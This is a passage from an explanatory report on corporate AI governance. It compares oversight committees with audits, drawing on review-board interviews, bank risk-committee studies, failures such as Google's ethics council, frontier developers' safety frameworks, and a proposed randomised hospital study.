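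The following January, an auditor checks whether the team met those conditions. The auditor also examines the committee by drawing a random sample of 40 AI systems in use from purchase records rather than the committee's own list, and finds that six never went to the committee. The committee may have carefully reviewed every proposal it received, but it never saw about one in seven of the sampled systems.

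A committee that approved all 50 proposals it saw last year also needs closer examination. Project teams may have dropped their weak ideas before the meeting, or the members may approve whatever they are shown. The auditor can count how many proposals the committee changed or delayed, and check whether members saw the test results or only the project team's summary.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance Mechanisms* (Beulen and Dans, 2026) places steering committees in the second line of the three lines model and audit in the third. Internal auditors can therefore attend committee meetings and advise, but should not vote.

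### Eight review boards

The most detailed account of these committees comes from Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. In the summer of 2023 they interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science, mostly in technical roles. Eight had a review board at their organisation, and no two boards worked in quite the same way:

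| Sector | What the board reviews | When it meets | Power to stop a project | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Depends on risk | Quarterly | No | Not specified |
| Technology | Documents | Before releases | No | Undecided |
| Health | Everything | Before releases | Yes, by majority vote | Approvals, problems caught before launch |
| Health | Documents | Monthly | Yes, by unanimous vote | Undecided |
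| Health | Everything | Monthly and as needed | Yes, co-chairs decide | Tools registered, number and outcome of reviews |
| Health | What developers submit | Members work separately | No | Not specified |
| Finance | Everything, in more depth if risky | Members work separately | Yes, by consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance | Everything, in more depth if risky | Members work separately | Yes, by consensus | No public failures |

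Five of the eight boards could stop a project. Five of the eight relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from people whose main job was something else. At one financial company, the board approved low-risk models almost instantly but took two weeks to a month on complex ones. At one health organisation, full approval could take more than a year if the system ran alongside electronic health records. A delay that long may be justified for a risky system, but it also gives staff a reason to avoid the board.

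None of the interviewees could say what result would count as success. The number of approvals goes up whether or not the board improves anything, and a year without a public failure may just be luck. The number of problems caught before launch is a better measure, but a high count could mean either that the board is watchful or that developers are careless.

Many organisations give their AI overseers little power. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) surveyed 351 organisations about the authority of their most senior AI governance role, which could be a person or a committee. Of the 285 that answered, 58 (20 per cent) said it could approve or veto systems, 113 called it advisory but influential, and 39 called it symbolic. When asked whom the role reported to, 79 of the 282 senior managers who answered said they did not know. The survey may understate the problem, because the researchers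 looked for organisations that already showed some public sign of using or governing AI.

### The studies that favour committees

Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards appeared to be the most actively used and impactful of the approaches they examined. Their interviews support the claim about use better than the claim about impact. In their small sample, eight organisations had a board, while only two, both in finance, used impact assessments or external audits. The researchers could not compare the approaches' results because nobody had a clear measure of them.

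Ten interviewees gave reasons why audits or assessments were hard to introduce. Four said nobody had defined what makes an audit effective, three said their company did not believe it needed one, and two mentioned the expense. One pointed out that audit paperwork is useless if the company uses legal privilege to withhold it. These are good explanations of why audits were rare, but they do not show that audits achieve less than boards.

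The study also had no category for internal audit, the closest alternative to an internal board. Hadley and colleagues chose technical staff, who may not know what happens elsewhere in a large organisation. Both organisations that used audits or assessments also had a board, so the sample contained no example of an audit working without one. The researchers say their findings are not meant to apply broadly, and they call for a quantitative comparison.

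Beulen and Dans interviewed 23 chief data officers and similar executives in early 2025, and held a workshop with 31 European chief data officers that September. They concluded that a steering committee is currently the most important way to govern AI, with clear ownership of models and good relations with the people affected as preconditions. They called audits, impact assessments and staff training "hygiene" mechanisms, apparently meaning basic necessities that do not set an organisation apart.

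However, the interviewers did not ask anyone to rank committees against audits. They asked separately whether organisations benefit from each, and the answers were generally positive about both. The workshop did produce scores, from 1 to 7, but for a different set of proposals:

| Proposal for governing AI agents | Average score |
|---|---|
| More business involvement | 5.8 |
| More effort to look after models and data | 5.4 |
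| More staff awareness of AI | 5.2 |
| AI tools to help govern AI | 4.5 |
| More audit effort and more frequent assessments | 4.4 |

The list did not include a steering committee. Audit scored lowest, but by only 0.1 points, and the question was whether organisations should do *more* auditing, so an executive who thought the current audits were valuable and sufficient would have given it a low score.

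The choice of participants also matters. Beulen and Dans found the interviewees through their own professional network, and one of the two researchers is a chief data officer. People in that job are likely to sit on a steering committee and to be audited, so they probably would not prefer audits. The interviewees also valued the committee partly for choosing which AI projects to fund, which auditors do not do. But one thought committees could be slow and hinder innovation, another thought they might not suit companies with less than €250 million in revenue, and a third complained that collective responsibility leaves no single person to blame.

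The largest differences come from a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) of 975 executives with some responsibility for AI, all at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Executives whose company monitored its AI in real time were 34 per cent more likely to report that AI had improved revenue growth, and 65 per cent more likely to report cost savings. For example, if 45 of 100 executives at companies without monitoring reported better growth, about 60 of 100 at companies with monitoring would report it.

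In a UK press release, EY (2025) says that respondents with an oversight committee reported "35% more revenue growth" and 40 per cent gains in cost savings and employee satisfaction. This probably means, as in the global release, that more of them reported an improvement, although the literal wording is that their revenue grew faster.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a company that already profits from AI can more easily afford a committee. The average company had also adopted seven of the ten measures in the survey, so companies with a committee probably had many other safeguards. EY sells assurance and consulting services, so it benefits if companies believe that governance is profitable.

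EY's survey could have compared committees with audits. *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that 61 per cent of companies outside technology, media and telecommunications had a committee, and the same share carried out independent assessments of their AI governance. But EY published only the gains linked to monitoring and committees, so readers cannot tell whether independent assessments were not linked to gains or EY left the result out.

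Revenue also doesn't measure harm, since a hiring tool that rejects suitable applicants can save its owner money. EY asked about losses from AI risks, and 99 per cent of the companies reported some. It says that companies with monitoring and committees see "far fewer risks", but gives no figure for committees to support this.

### What risk committees did for banks

Banks offer better evidence, because researchers can follow them for years and measure risk without asking anyone's opinion. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, later published in the *Journal of Finance*, studied 72 large US banking groups. They gave each a yearly score for the strength of its risk management, based on six facts:

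- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The score therefore reflects the chief risk officer's standing more than the committee. The researchers measured a bank's risk as its average share price fall on the worst 5 per cent of trading days each year. Banks with higher scores before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had smaller falls, fewer bad loans and better profits during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower risk in the next, after adjusting for size and lasting differences between banks.

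Cautious banks might both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk managers. Some of the results support this explanation, since banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that a change in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result. But they believe both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to separate.

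The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test by requiring listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) describes a study that compared banks that already complied with banks that had to change, before and after the law. The study also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with similar banks just below it. Across 120 versions of the analysis, the new committees and officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3 per cent, significantly higher risk in 14 per cent, and no significant change in the rest.

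In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) also found no fall in risk at banks that the Act forced to adopt a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if the members had more risk expertise. In interviews, the researchers found that the committees actively monitored management rather than just approving its proposals, but that the tasks required by regulators left less room for this.

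The simplest interpretation is that a committee does little if the bank does not want one. An AI law requiring every company to have an ethics board could easily have as little effect. Similarly, surgical checklists came to be used in almost every operation in Ontario without a clear fall in deaths. Expertise and standing may help, but the voluntary committees are weaker evidence of this because cautious banks may have been more likely to create them.

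JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012 despite having both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out. This loss does not show that the committee was useless, since nobody knows what the bank would have lost without it. None of the banking research compares committees with audits.

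### How committees fail

Google's outside ethics council failed before it could do any work. The company announced it on 26 March 2019, with eight members who would advise on matters such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reported that the council was to meet four times that year. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that almost a thousand Google staff, academics and others had signed a letter against its membership. Within a week, one person declined to join; staff also petitioned against another. Google ended the council nine days after announcing it, saying in a statement quoted by Time that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

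The protest was about who sat on the council, but the more basic weakness in its design was that Google had created it, asked it only for advice and could abolish it at will. A better choice of members would have prevented the protest, but the council would still have had no power over any product.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that reviewed its products. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid public criticism. The company had been free to ignore the board's advice. Members of an outside board can at least resign in public, which is much harder for employees on an internal one.

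Failures of internal committees tend to be harder to notice. *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution?* (Lu, 2026) identifies the warning sign as nobody being able to say who may pause a system when the evidence turns bad. Many companies also put responsible AI under the executive who has to meet the targets for AI growth. Lu suggests that boards ask for the name of the person who can stop a high-profile launch, and when that person last did so. The second question is more useful because almost any company can provide a name.

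Committees also face financial pressure. Thirteen of the 17 people whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed mentioned a tension between responsible AI and profit, and three feared that companies would cut responsible AI work in a downturn. Committees are easy to cut because the failures they prevent are hard to show.

A committee's approval can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, gives the example of a model that an organisation adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank them. Similarly, staff may start to follow a tool that was only supposed to advise them. The approval on file then no longer matches how the system is used. Erpenbach recommends that boards treat major model updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software as reasons to reopen an approval. Someone still has to tell the committee about the change, but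 an auditor can find unreported changes by comparing the approved use with the actual one.

### Oversight at leading AI developers

Few leading AI developers have published evidence of strong oversight committees or of internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. A score of 100 per cent on a criterion means the framework fully commits to that practice.

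The assessment found board-level risk oversight at three developers. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, each scored 90 per cent. OpenAI's board has a safety committee and can reverse management's decisions. Anthropic scored only 25 per cent because it has no dedicated risk committee, although its whole board receives safety reports. Below board level, only G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, had a proper management risk committee.

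OpenAI also has an advisory group that reviews the evidence on each model and makes recommendations, but the company's framework lets executives decide without the group. The group's influence therefore depends on executives choosing to wait for its advice, and the board's power to reverse executives' decisions is the stronger safeguard.

The companies scored no better on internal audit than on oversight committees. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent. Microsoft says that its framework is subject to independent internal audit, but it does not say whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed the procedure. External audit was somewhat more common. G42 promised an external audit every year, and Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its own procedures.

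By contrast, ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Most developers have written down how they make this decision, but not who outside management could overrule it or check it afterwards.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their documents, which may differ from what they do. A developer could have an excellent committee it has never described publicly, or a well-described one that rarely meets. Companies may also have changed their frameworks since. Still, a developer that copied the best governance practice of each of its competitors would have scored 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent, which suggests that good governance is achievable.

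### Strengths and weaknesses side by side

| | Oversight committee | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can stop or change a project if the organisation has given it that power | Reports and recommends, while managers or the board decide |
| Timing | Before and during a project | Usually afterwards, for a set period |
| Independence | Members often work for the managers whose projects they review | Stronger if the auditors answer to the board and had no part in the project |
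| Expertise | Can combine, say, doctors, lawyers and engineers | Auditors know how to test evidence but may need help with AI |
| Evidence | Mostly what the project team presents | Samples, records and tests that the auditor chooses |

Audits and oversight committees are each strongest where the other is weak. Lu describes an unnamed European bank whose new credit model seemed a success until, two weeks after launch, monitoring showed that it was turning down more people from poorer and more diverse areas. The model had been trained on records of the bank's past lending, which nobody had audited for bias. A committee could have asked before the launch whether those records were biased, but it would have needed something like an audit to find out.

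An oversight committee can gain some of the benefits of an audit by requiring someone outside the project team to test a risky system before the committee approves it, and by asking for the full results. Auditors are less able to take on a committee's role, because an auditor who starts to approve projects is no longer independent of them.

### Which to set up first

An organisation about to launch its first risky AI systems should usually start with a committee, or at least a named person who can refuse approval. An auditor needs criteria, but in a new programme nobody may have decided what error rate is acceptable or who is responsible for the model. The committee can settle these questions, and the auditor can then use its decisions as criteria.

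A committee can also catch more faulty systems than auditors do. Suppose a company launches 20 systems a year, four of which have a serious fault. A committee that reviews all 20 and notices half of the faults would prevent two bad launches. Auditors with time to examine five systems, picked at random, would on average examine only one of the four, after it was already in use. They would do better if they chose the riskiest systems, but they would still find faults only after launch.

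Audit is the better first investment for a company that already runs 200 unreviewed systems, because a committee that looks only at new proposals would leave every existing fault in place. Audit is also the better choice if a committee exists but the board suspects that staff bypass it, or if customers or a regulator need independent evidence, because a second committee would not help with either problem.

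A small organisation may not need a standing committee. It could give one senior person the power to stop a system and pay an outsider to audit its riskiest system. Interviewees told Hadley and colleagues that a single decision-maker is fast and clearly responsible, but may lack broad knowledge, have a conflict of interest or leave. The outside audit would partly make up for the lack of knowledge and the conflict of interest.

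If the committee has no power to stop anything, there is little reason to put it first. Like auditors, it would give advice that managers can ignore, but its advice would be based on worse evidence.

### A study that could settle the ranking

To find out which works better, researchers would need to assign committees and audits at random and then measure harm in the same way everywhere. Hospitals would suit such a study, because many of them use similar models and already record what happens to patients. The researchers could divide hospitals into four groups:

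| | No new audit | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| **No new committee** | Current practice | Audit only |
| **Committee that can stop projects** | Committee only | Both |

The last group matters because audits might make committees work better, for instance by exposing systems that bypassed committee review. If so, it would make sense to have both, whichever did better alone.

After two or three years, a separate team that did not know which group each hospital was in would test a sample of its AI systems. The team would count serious faults, defined before the study began, such as a model that misses more than a set share of deteriorating patients in any large patient group. It should not count audit findings or committee rejections, because those counts would make each method look good simply for being active. The team would also need to record costs, delays and useful systems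 that never launched, because a committee could avoid all faulty systems by blocking everything, including systems that would benefit patients.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 30 per cent of systems have a serious fault under one method and 20 per cent under the other. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of systems in each group would have to be about:

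(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290

This assumes that faults occur independently, but systems in the same hospital share staff and habits. If the team tests ten systems per hospital and the correlation between their faults is 0.1, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many systems. That is about 550 systems, or 55 hospitals, in each group and 220 hospitals overall. Far more US hospitals than that already use predictive models, so the main obstacles would be money and persuading hospitals to accept random assignment.

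A cheaper option is to copy the method of the Dodd-Frank research: wait for a law that requires committees or audits only in organizations above a certain size, then compare those just above the threshold with those just below it. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but there are too few such companies for this comparison. A law on hospitals, banks or employers would give researchers many more organizations to compare, and the evidence would be stronger if legislators introduced the requirement a year earlier in some randomly chosen regions.
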